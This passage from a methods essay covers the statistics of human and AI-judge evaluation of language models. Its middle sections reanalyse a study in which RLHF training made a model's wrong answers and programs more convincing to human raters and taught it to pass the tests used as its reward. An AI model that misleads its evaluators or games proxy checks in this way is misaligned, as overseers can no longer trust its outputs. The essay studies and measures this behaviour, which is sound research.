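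Zouhar and colleagues used data from past machine-translation competitions to test several ways of choosing items with the help of automatic quality scores. The best method needed about 71% as many items as random selection to rank the models equally accurately, and choosing the items where the models' outputs differed most needed 77%. Picking hard items was riskier, because it needed 107% when difficulty had to be predicted from the source text alone. With crude automatic scores that only match strings of text, the selection methods did no better than random selection.

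AI judges can also save human time. The simplest method is to have an AI judge score every output, group the outputs by score, have people judge the same fraction of each group, and average only the human judgments. Liu and colleagues tested this on three datasets of human preferences. Without the grouping, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the estimate and the full human result) was 7% to 62% higher. Once they had ten groups, they gained little by also using the AI scores to correct the estimate. Even the best possible correction of the kind they studied removed only another 1% to 5% of the error.

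Taking more items from groups where the AI judge was unsure had mixed results across the 19 question-answering systems, ranging from a 50% reduction in squared error to a 72% increase. It worked when the groups the judge was confident about really were uniform. In the worst case, the judge was nearly certain about its top group, so the rule cut that group's human judgments from 25 to 5, but people approved only 77% of the answers in it. The rule could also make rankings worse while making most individual scores more accurate. With 250 judgments per system, it reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems but picked the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% when taking the same fraction of items from every group.

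### How much human work can an AI judge replace?

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) works out sample sizes for a two-stage design in which an AI judge rates every item and people rate a random subsample. Researchers average the AI ratings and add a correction based on the differences between the human and AI ratings in the subsample, weighting each difference by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. Because researchers set those chances themselves, the estimate remains valid in large samples even if the AI judge is poor, although a poor judge saves less work.

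The number of human ratings saved depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions from the AI ratings. If a study with only human raters would need n* ratings, the two-stage design needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²), however many items the AI judge rates. With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60, and Kim calculates that 65 human ratings are enough if the AI judge rates 2,000 items. With n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, increasing the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92. Concentrating the human ratings in strata where the AI judge predicts badly saves up to another 12.9% in Kim's examples, but barely 2% when the strata are fairly similar.

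A saving of two-thirds may not be possible when evaluating the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. Such a judge can replace at most half of the human labels. The proof covers any unbiased method that uses random samples and treats the scores as a black box. In their experiments, the possible savings stayed below half in almost every case, including some where the judge was the stronger model. The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

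High agreement between an AI judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its outputs at random, the judge agrees with the gold label 82% of the time, but its ratings carry no information about which outputs are right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping or improving an AI judge if ρ², the squared correlation between its ratings and the human ones, is below 0.2. When several models get the same items, it also advises having people rate every model's output on each item chosen for human review, because its corrections for paired comparisons require this. When the groups contain different documents, researchers can instead stratify within each group, as *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*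 (2026) proposes.

In studies of whether models mislead people, an AI judge is likely to save little human work, because it has to predict what raters will believe, including their mistakes. As a rough guide, the correlation between a program's actual correctness and the raters' judgments was 0.49 in Wen and colleagues' programming data, so ρ² is about 0.24, and even a judge that was always right could have replaced only about a quarter of the human work. The two simple tests that the researchers used as a reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgments, which would allow a saving of about 35%. But the trained model had learned to pass those tests, so they might predict raters' judgments less well for its programs than for the initial model's.

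## What goes wrong when results are computed only on wrong answers?

A false positive rate is computed only on a model's wrong outputs, and further training changes which outputs are wrong. If training mostly fixes errors that raters would have caught, the remaining errors are harder to spot on average. The false positive rate then rises even though no answer has become more convincing.

Suppose a model gets 100 items wrong. Sixty of the errors are obvious, and raters approve 20% of those outputs. The other 40 are subtle, and raters approve 60% of them. Further training fixes 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else.

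| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong outputs approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 (12 approved) | 40 (24 approved) | 36 of 100 | 36% |
| After | 10 (2 approved) | 40 (24 approved) | 26 of 50 | 52% |

The false positive rate rises by 16 points, although raters now accept wrong answers on 26 items instead of 36. If training had fixed 30 subtle errors instead, the rate would have fallen to 26% even though raters were no better at spotting mistakes. The true positive rate has the same problem, because a model that starts solving hard items may produce correct answers that raters struggle to recognize.

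Statisticians call this mistake post-treatment conditioning. Here the treatment is the training, and the researchers select outputs by correctness, which the training has changed. According to Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), simply selecting on such a variable gives no valid estimate of a treatment's effect unless the variable is essentially random, given the treatment and known background characteristics. Correctness is not random in this sense, because it depends on how hard the item is.

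### Comparing the same wrong items

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives a hypothetical example of a drug meant to improve quality of life two years later. In the example, 20% of patients would survive with or without the drug, and it raises their average quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another 40% would survive only with the drug, with a score of 600, and 20% would survive only without it, with a score of 800. The rest would die either way.

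The drug raises survival from 40% to 60% and adds 200 points for the only patients who have a score under both treatments. But a researcher who compares only survivors finds an average of 700 with the drug and 750 without it. The drug seems harmful because it keeps some very sick people alive, and their low scores pull down the average.

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification. Researchers group patients by whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. The treatment a patient receives can't change which group they belong to, so treated and untreated patients in the same group are comparable.

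For two models, the four groups are the items that both get right, that both get wrong, that only the initial model gets right and that only the trained model gets right. A change in the false positive rate makes sense only for the both-wrong subset, where each model has produced a wrong output for raters to judge. The quantity to estimate is

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | C₁ = 0, C₀ = 0]

Here Y is 1 if a rater approves the output and 0 if not, C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the trained and initial models. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) gives the same formula for patients who would survive under either treatment and calls the result the survivor average causal effect.

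In the worked example, both models are wrong on the same 50 items, of which 10 have obvious errors and 40 have subtle ones. The false positive rate on these items is 52% both before and after training, so the artificial increase disappears.

This method is much easier to apply to models than to patients. A patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that nobody therefore knows which patients belong to the group of interest, that the group might be tiny or empty, and that estimates for it need assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. Researchers can run both models on every item and check the outputs against the gold label, so they know which items belong to the subset.

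Wen and colleagues made a good decision in comparing false positive rates on items that both models got wrong. The rates rose by 18 to 24 points on these items, so the rise can't come from the trained model having solved the easy items. The comparison was especially closely matched in the reading task because each question had only one wrong option. Both models therefore defended the same false answer, and only their arguments differed.

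### Limits of the both-wrong subset

Wrong programs can vary in how wrong they are, much more than wrong answers to a two-option question can. A program counted as wrong whether it failed one unit test or all of them. In one pair that Wen and colleagues show, the initial model's program passed none of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. In another, the figures were 34.2% and 44.7%. Raters who approved the trained model's programs in these cases were still mistaken, but the programs were closer to being right. In other pairs the initial model's program passed more tests, so we can't tell from the examples whether the trained model's wrong programs were better or worse on average. Comparing the average share of tests passed by each model's programs in the subset would help answer this.

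Restricting the comparison to items that both models get wrong also works less well when a model gives different answers on different runs. Suppose that on every item, the initial model makes an obvious error 60% of the time and a subtle one 40% of the time. The trained model makes an obvious error 10% of the time and a subtle one 40% of the time, and is right the other 50%. If researchers take one output per model, the items that both models get wrong are a random half of the total. On that half, the false positive rate is 36% for the initial model and 52% for the trained model, as in the first example. The trained model's errors are more convincing on average only because it makes fewer obvious ones, and using the subset removes none of this artificial increase.

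This problem doesn't arise if each model always gives the same output for an item. Otherwise, researchers can also report the share of all outputs that were both wrong and approved. In this example, that share falls from 36% to 26%.

A result for the both-wrong subset may also be weak evidence about other items. In the reading task, the subset could have been almost half of the dataset or only a small part of it. The initial model answered B on 88.5% of questions. Suppose the right answers are evenly split between A and B and neither model does better than chance. If the trained model answered B 98% of the time, both models would be wrong on about 43% of questions. If it answered A 98% of the time, both would be wrong on only 6 or 7%. In either case, the sample would contain about 100 both-wrong items, because the researchers fixed that number in advance.

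The subset also changes whenever one of the models changes. This may be why the same initial model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in the task-specific reading setting and 46.7% in the general-reward setting, but different raters, newly generated outputs or chance could also explain the gap. With about 100 independent judgments for each rate, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, larger than the 5.7-point gap.

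Even if chance played no part, we couldn't rank the two rewards by comparing the increases of 24.1 and 23.5 points, because the two figures may come from different questions. The same caution applies to the control experiment, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness and found a much smaller increase in the false positive rate. The control model got more items right, so fewer of the 160 items in that experiment were answered wrongly by both models, and those that remained were probably harder.

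In medical studies, the group of patients who would survive under either treatment can change during follow-up, so estimates at one year and at two years may describe different people, according to *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026). Similarly, a developer who compares five stages of training with the initial model gets five subsets of items that both models got wrong. Using only the items that every version gets wrong would make the five results comparable but leave fewer and harder items.

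*Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites a practical objection to principal stratification, which is that nobody can observe a patient's group when choosing the treatment. Someone choosing a model similarly doesn't know which of their future questions both models would get wrong. They would usually care more about how often each model gives them a wrong answer that they believe. The both-wrong subset is better suited to studying whether training made the model's errors more convincing.

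### Are raters more lenient or less discerning?

A higher false positive rate can mean that raters approve more answers of every kind, or that they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate these two explanations.

In this theory, each output gives the rater some impression of being correct. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions of correct and wrong outputs overlap. The rater approves every output whose impression exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold means more leniency. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). If both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread, then

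d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose raters approve 90% of a model's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If they lower their threshold by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to 49% and the true positive rate to 96%, while d′ stays the same. If the false positive rate rises to 49% but the true positive rate stays at 90%, d′ falls to about 1.3. The false positive rate is the same in both cases, so we need the true positive rate to tell them apart.

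The model can also cause what looks like leniency. If training makes all outputs equally more persuasive, whether right or wrong, the rates change exactly as if raters had lowered their threshold. Raters accept more errors, but they also accept more correct answers. This is the more relevant possibility in the study by Wen and colleagues, because raters did not know which model had produced each output and could hardly have applied a softer standard to one model unless something in its outputs prompted it.

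Wen and colleagues also compared raters' confidence, but again only for wrong outputs. After the model was trained, raters on the reading task more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, while on the programming task the increase was mainly at 75%. With the same breakdown for correct outputs, readers could have calculated the approval rates for correct and wrong outputs at several confidence levels and seen whether raters had become worse at telling them apart.

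We can get part of the answer from three rates that cover the whole dataset. Let a be the approval rate, e the evaluation error rate and p correctness. Each is the sum of two kinds of output:

- a = right-and-approved + wrong-and-approved
- e = wrong-and-approved + right-and-rejected
- p = right-and-approved + right-and-rejected

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves twice the share of wrong-and-approved outputs. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second leaves twice the share of right-and-approved outputs. So

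wrong-and-approved = (a + e − p) / 2

right-and-approved = (a − e + p) / 2

The formulas also apply to changes in the rates, provided that all three rates use the same weights. The table applies them to the three settings, in percentage points. It uses zero for the change in correctness in the second and third settings, where the paper describes correctness as barely increasing.

| Setting | Approval | Error rate | Correctness | Wrong-and-approved | Right-and-approved |
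|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | −1.8 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | 0 (assumed) | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | 0 (assumed) | +14.4 | −0.1 |

In the general-reward setting, almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. This result does not depend much on the exact change in correctness, because an error of one point in that change moves each of the last two columns by only half a point. If correctness had risen by 2 points instead of falling by 1.8, raters would still have approved 7.4 more wrong outputs per 100 and only 2 more correct ones.

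We can also use the decomposition to check whether the both-wrong subset was unusual. About half of the reading answers were wrong. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a blog post setting out their critique, Chandna and colleagues measured 35% correctness for the initial programming model, so about 65% of its programs were wrong. If false positive rates had risen as much on all wrong outputs as they did in the subset, raters would have approved about 12 more wrong outputs per 100 in each setting. The increases in the table are 9, 11 and 14, so the rise in false positive rates seems to extend beyond the subset.

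If leniency alone had produced this pattern, right-and-approved outputs should have increased more than estimated. This comparison assumes that the initial model's false positive rate in the subset applied to all its wrong outputs. In the general-reward setting, a lower threshold that added 9.3 points of wrong-and-approved outputs should then have added about 6 points of right-and-approved ones, but the estimated change is 0.1. The expected gain is about 10 points for the task-specific reward, compared with an estimated change of −4.8, and about 6 points for programming, compared with −0.1.

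All three estimates therefore suggest worse discrimination, but they are imprecise. Wen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. If the roughly 250 judgments per model were independent, the standard error of each change in right-and-approved outputs would be about 4 points. The confidence interval for the general-reward setting would then run from about −8 to +8, which includes the 6 points that leniency alone would produce. The interval for programming would also include the change expected from leniency alone. Only the task-specific result is clearly inconsistent with leniency alone.

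Changes in raters' error rates also cause trouble when researchers try to correct approval rates for raters' mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a correction for AI judges, and the same algebra applies to people:

correctness = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Researchers use a smaller set of outputs with known labels to measure how often the judge approves correct outputs and how often it approves wrong ones. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Its uncorrected approval rate then overstates the share of correct outputs when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

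The correction fails if training changes the judge's error rates and researchers keep using the old ones. Suppose a model is right half the time before and after training, and the judge always approves 90% of its right answers. If the false positive rate rises from 30% to 42%, overall approval rises from 60% to 66%. With the old rates, the formula estimates accuracy as (66 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 60%, so the model seems ten points more accurate when it has only become more misleading. Researchers who want to detect misleading behavior have to measure both rates again for each model.

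### Results that leave out the ties

Studies of persuasion and preference can have a related problem when they report only the comparisons that had a winner. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known figure of this kind. In the study, 900 people in the United States each had a short debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

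According to the abstract, GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time "in debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive". Each participant had only one opponent, so GPT-4 and a human never competed to persuade the same person, although the abstract's wording suggests a count of such contests with the draws left out.

The 64.4% figure appears to come from a statistical model instead. Salvi and colleagues estimated that debating the personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, and 1.812 / 2.812 is 64.4%. This conversion is exact for an outcome with two levels, such as whether a participant ended above 3 on the scale. If we pick one participant from each group and only one of them ended above 3, there is a 64.4% chance that this person debated GPT-4, if the model is right. On a continuous scale without ties, the same odds ratio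 would correspond to about a 60% chance that the participant who debated GPT-4 ended with greater agreement, under the usual logistic model.

Leaving out ties makes a difference look larger. Suppose 40% of pairs had tied. GPT-4 would then have been more persuasive in about 39% of all pairs and less persuasive in 21%. Counting each tie as half a win gives GPT-4 a win rate of 59%, compared with 64% when ties are left out. Statisticians who analyze clinical trials also have to choose whether to count ties. Song, Verbeeck and colleagues contrast the win ratio, which ignores ties, with the win odds, which include them, in *The Win Odds*. In this example the win ratio is 1.8 and the win odds are 1.4.

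A new version of a model can also change how many comparisons end in a tie. If the old version wins 30 of 100 comparisons with a competitor, loses 20 and ties 50, it wins 60% of those that aren't ties. If the new version wins 15, loses 5 and ties 80, it wins 75%, although its lead is still 10 comparisons in 100. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately shows that the lead hasn't changed.

The main finding of Salvi and colleagues does not depend on the 64.4%, because it also appears in a simpler analysis without any such condition. Participants' opinions moved 0.36 points further toward the opponent's side when the opponent was the personalized GPT-4 than when it was a human (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60). The claim about personalization is now weaker. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the p-value for GPT-4 with personal information against GPT-4 without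 it from 0.04 to 0.07. The study therefore gives good evidence that the personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than people, but not that the personal information was the reason.

Another of its analyses does condition on something that happened after treatment. Participants who thought they had debated an AI agreed more with their opponent, so Salvi and colleagues repeated the main analysis controlling for this belief. The increase in the odds fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%, and they concluded that the belief was not enough to explain the effect. But participants stated their belief after the debate, and the researchers suggest that a well-written argument might have led people to suspect an AI. If so, persuasive arguments affected both the belief and the opinion, and controlling for the belief could bias the estimate in either direction. Randomly telling some participants who their opponent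 was would be a better test.

### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

Studies of people who work with an AI assistant often measure over-reliance, usually as the share of the assistant's wrong advice that people follow. This is a false positive rate, except that people act on the output instead of rating it. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, the share of correct advice that people reject.

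Computing over-reliance only on the AI's wrong answers is safe if all participants see the same answers. Suppose one group sees the assistant's answers with explanations and another sees the same answers without them. Both groups face the same wrong answers, so the difference in over-reliance comes from the effect of the explanations on how people handle those errors.

The same problem arises when researchers compare two assistants. Suppose each handles 1,000 cases. Assistant A is wrong in 100 and people follow 40 of its errors, while assistant B is wrong in 20 and people follow 12. Over-reliance is 40% for A and 60% for B, but B has led people into less than a third as many mistakes. B's errors may be harder to spot, or people may have stopped checking an assistant that is almost always right. The second would be a real change in behavior, but researchers could miss it if they added extra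 wrong answers to save money, because people who see frequent errors are likely to stay more alert.

Comparing the assistants only on cases that both get wrong would help to separate these explanations, but there are at most 20 such cases here. With one judgment per case for each assistant, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 percentage points. More accurate models have even fewer wrong answers in common. If two models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, 1,000 items will contain only two or three that both get wrong.

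## Is the sample size the number of ratings, items or raters?

Suppose three people produce 1,000 ratings, about 333 each. If one of them prefers long answers, that preference affects all of that person's ratings. Those ratings measure one person's taste very precisely, but they can't show how many other people share it. For a claim about users in general, the study has sampled only three users. The same problem arises with items. If 1,000 people compare two models' answers to one question, we learn a lot about how the models compare on that question, but very little about how they compare on others.

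The usual formula for a standard error assumes that the ratings are independent. When ratings share a rater or an item, the result is usually too small, sometimes by a factor of four or five.

### Where the variation comes from

In a crossed design, each rater judges many items and each item has many raters. A standard model for one score in such a study is

score = model effect + rater + item + rater-by-model + item-by-model + noise

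The rater term is a rater's general strictness, and the item term is how easy the item is for every model. The rater-by-model term is how much one rater favors a particular model compared with other raters. The item-by-model term is how well an item suits a particular model. Noise is everything else, such as a lapse of attention or an unusually good output.

Treating the rater and item terms as random effects means regarding the study's raters and items as samples from larger populations. The variances of the terms are called variance components, and they determine how precise the comparison is. If R raters score both models on the same I items, the rater and item terms cancel out. The variance of the difference between the two models' average scores is then

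2 × [σ²(rater-by-model) / R + σ²(item-by-model) / I + σ²(noise) / (R × I)]

Adding items shrinks the second and third parts but not the rater-by-model part, and adding raters doesn't shrink the item-by-model part. If each rater judges only one model, differences in strictness between raters no longer cancel, and the variance grows by 2 × σ²(rater) / R, where R is now the number of raters per model.

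The table uses invented variances for a seven-point scale: 0.1 for rater-by-model, 0.4 for item-by-model and 1.0 for noise. A "pair" is one rater's scores for both models on one item.

| Raters | Items | Pairs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the same 300 for everyone | 900 | 0.27 |
| 3 | the same 3,000 for everyone | 9,000 | 0.26 |
| 300 | the same 3 for everyone | 900 | 0.52 |
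| 3,000 | the same 3 for everyone | 9,000 | 0.52 |
| 15 | the same 60 for everyone | 900 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 30 different items each | 900 | 0.10 |
| 900 | 1 different item each | 900 | 0.06 |

With three raters, using ten times as many items reduces the standard error from 0.27 to 0.26, and it would still be 0.26 with infinitely many items. A researcher who treated the pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.06 for every row with 900 pairs, which is correct only for the last of those rows.

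Having few raters also makes it hard to estimate how much raters vary. With three raters, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two, so the interval in the top row extends more than a point on each side. If the true gap between the models were 0.3 points, that study would have only about 10% power to detect it. Thirty raters with 30 items each would give more than 80% power from the same number of ratings.

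In the study by Wen and colleagues, 35 people rated the reading task but only 10 rated the programs. About 250 independent judgments per model would give a standard error of roughly 4.5 points for a change in the error rate. If training raised some raters' true error rates more than others', with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the standard error would be about 5 points with 35 raters and 6.5 with 10. The programming result therefore depends more on which raters were chosen, although the two tasks had similar numbers of judgments.

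### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades, mostly as it arises in experiments on words. A typical experiment might have a few dozen people read some nouns and some verbs. Researchers would treat the people as a sample but the words as a fixed set, as if no others existed, and still draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

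Psychologists commonly ran one test across participants, called F1, and another across items, called F2. Clark recommended combining them:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

The combined statistic, min F′, is always smaller than F1 (across participants) or F2 (across items), so it reaches significance less often. In an example from Schuurman (2011), an effect was significant across participants and marginal across items, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.195. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when items vary little or when the treatment affects everyone similarly.

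In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology, where researchers often show participants a small set of photographs or descriptions and then generalize to the kinds of people these depict. They proposed fitting one statistical model with random effects for both participants and stimuli, which is essentially the crossed model above. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, discusses their paper.

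Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledged that Clark's argument had deeply influenced the field but argued that researchers had misunderstood it. According to Schuurman's summary, Raaijmakers objected that experimenters rarely pick their items at random. They often match the items across conditions or rotate them among participants, and Raaijmakers held that if they do this carefully, the test across participants is enough.

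Giving two AI models the same items is a form of matching, but it doesn't remove the item-by-model term, so in AI studies the objection justifies dropping only part of the correction.

AI researchers also tend to make the reverse of the mistake Clark described. They average the raters' scores for each item and then test only across items.

### Counting reviews, ideas or reviewers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the main comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* three times, each time counting something different as the sample. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Si's team took 49 that the system ranked highly and 49 that Si picked by hand, with 17 ideas in both sets. An AI model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in one style, and 79 expert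 reviewers wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10, without knowing the source of any idea.

The table gives the p-values for each AI set against the human ideas.

| Score | AI ideas | By review (109 AI, 119 human) | By idea (49 AI, 49 human) | By reviewer (65 to 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Ranked by AI | below 0.01 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Novelty | Picked by hand | below 0.001 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
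| Excitement | Ranked by AI | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Excitement | Picked by hand | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Overall | Ranked by AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Overall | Picked by hand | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The novelty result is significant in all three tests. The AI-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty across reviews, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Two other results, excitement for the AI-ranked ideas and the overall score for the hand-picked ones, are significant by review and by reviewer but not by idea. Each idea came from either a person or the AI, so differences in quality between ideas don't cancel out as item difficulty does when two models answer the same question. Collecting more reviews of the same ideas doesn't average out those differences either.

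None of the three tests accounts for all the overlap among reviewers and ideas. Averaging by idea ignores that one reviewer may have scored several ideas, and averaging by reviewer ignores that several reviewers scored the same idea. Si and colleagues therefore also fitted a model with random effects for reviewer and idea. The standard error of the novelty gap for the AI-ranked ideas is 0.33 in this model, compared with about 0.23 by review and 0.27 by idea. It is larger partly because the model also lets the gap vary among the seven topics.

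The combined model gives a p-value for novelty of 0.023 for the AI-ranked ideas and 0.003 for the hand-picked ones. The researchers corrected for testing five kinds of score in the tests by review and by idea, but apparently not in this model. Multiplying by five, as they seem to have done in those tests, gives about 0.11 and 0.015. The evidence that reviewers found AI ideas more novel is therefore solid for the hand-picked set but less certain for the set that the AI ranked without help. The model also has no reviewer-by-source term, so it doesn't allow for some reviewers especially liking AI ideas. The test by reviewer does allow for this, and the novelty result passes it.

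### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 reviewers, again unaware of each idea's source, wrote 181 reviews.

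This time the choice of unit changes the conclusion. When the unit was the review, the human ideas scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, each with a p-value of 0.01. When the unit was the idea, no difference was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.175. The tests by review were one-sided, for lower AI scores only, while the tests by idea were two-sided. Making the tests by idea one-sided would at best halve the smallest p-value to about 0.09, so this difference doesn't explain the discrepancy.

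The idea is the better unit here because the researchers randomly assigned whole projects. Each project combines an idea with the person who carried it out, and four or five reviewers scored the result. If that person ran the experiments badly, all of the project's scores would tend to be lower. More reviews would measure the 43 projects more precisely but wouldn't add any projects.

The study gives good evidence that the AI's earlier advantage disappeared. Si and colleagues compared each idea's scores before and after it was carried out. The average effectiveness score barely changed for human ideas but fell by 1.9 points for AI ideas. The AI ideas also fell significantly further on novelty, excitement and overall quality, even when each idea was counted as one observation. Measuring the change in each idea's scores removes much of the stable variation in quality between ideas, so 43 projects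 were enough to detect these differences.

The fall may be somewhat exaggerated. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness beforehand, while each full set of AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. Some of those high scores were probably due to luck, so new reviewers would have given lower ones anyway.

### When raters vary more than what researchers compare

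*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzes part of POPQUORN, a public dataset of people's judgments of text, and shows how far off standard errors can be. In that part, 262 raters scored 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, giving about 13,000 ratings. The dataset's creators had analyzed these ratings with a random effect for comments but none for raters, and had reported that raters' age, race and other traits affected the scores.

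Maurer and colleagues reproduced that analysis, and 14 of its 16 estimated effects were significant. When they added a random intercept for each rater, to account for some raters being stricter than others, none were significant. The estimates hardly changed. For raters aged 30 to 34, for example, the estimated effect went from −0.279 to −0.277, but its standard error rose from 0.042 to 0.150 and its p-value rose from less than one in a billion to 0.066. That is still weak evidence of an effect, so the result doesn't prove that age makes no difference.

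The size of the increase follows from a standard approximation. If each rater gives m ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

POPQUORN has about 50 ratings per rater. Accounting for which ratings came from the same rater made the standard errors about 3.5 times larger, and so the variance about 12.5 times larger. This implies a correlation of a little under 0.25 between ratings from the same rater. For questions about rater traits, the 13,000 ratings carry only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

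Maurer and colleagues studied raters, not AI models, but the same lesson applies directly to between-rater designs, in which each person rates only one model. The model a person saw is a characteristic of that rater, like age, so fifty ratings from each person need the same correction.

In a within-rater design, differences in strictness cancel out, but raters can still disagree about which model is better. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight AI models used emojis to summarize the emotion of sentences. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, every model's output for 290 Bangla sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings.

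The choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the total variation in scores, and differences in raters' average scores accounted for 22.1%. This contrast mostly reflects how strictly each rater scored, with averages of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The serious problem was that the raters preferred different models.

An F-test compares the variation between models with an estimate of the variation expected by chance. Sadab and Sakhawat found an F of 18.62 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when they used the residual noise as that estimate. When they instead used the raters' disagreements about models, F fell to 0.59 and the p-value rose to 0.76. The second estimate is the right one if the three raters are meant to represent Bangla speakers in general. Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differed significantly in a test across sentences and none did in a test across raters.

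The ranking was just as unstable. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish first or last depending on which rater was removed. This was partly because one rater gave much higher scores to outputs with more emojis and another did not.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that they would need 27 raters for a reliable ranking, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. The claim about three raters follows from the variance formula, but 27 is probably too low, because the calculation seems to treat the whole observed spread in the models' average scores as real. With an F below 1, that spread is no larger than we would expect from the raters' disagreements alone. The models may not differ at all, in which case no number of raters would produce a reliable ranking. Three people are also too few to estimate how much raters typically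 disagree.

### When is a fixed panel enough?

The raters in a study are not always a sample from a wider population. If a hospital wants an AI system for its own three radiologists, those three are the whole population of interest. The rater-by-model term then adds no uncertainty, because the study includes everyone whose opinion counts. Sadab and Sakhawat say their stricter test is right if the raters represent a wider population, but not if they are themselves the people under study.

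The objection is sound when the claim is only about the raters in the study. The claim "our three radiologists preferred system A" requires an allowance for other scans, but not for other radiologists. "Radiologists prefer system A" requires both, even if the raters are experts. Experts may disagree with one another less than crowd workers do, but a study has to show this, which requires more than one or two experts.

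Some cases fall in between. If 10 of a hospital's 12 radiologists take part, the study has sampled most of its population. Under sampling theory, the rater-by-model part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − 10/12, or one-sixth.

Few studies choose their raters at random, so a random effect for raters describes a hypothetical population of people like the ones who signed up, and the results may not apply to other people. The standard error still needs to include variation between raters, because leaving it out assumes that a new group recruited in the same way would agree exactly with this one.

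### Clustered standard errors

Researchers who don't want to fit a full crossed model can use clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of related scores, such as all the scores from one rater. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for scores that move together:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster, n is the number of scores and s̄ is their average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

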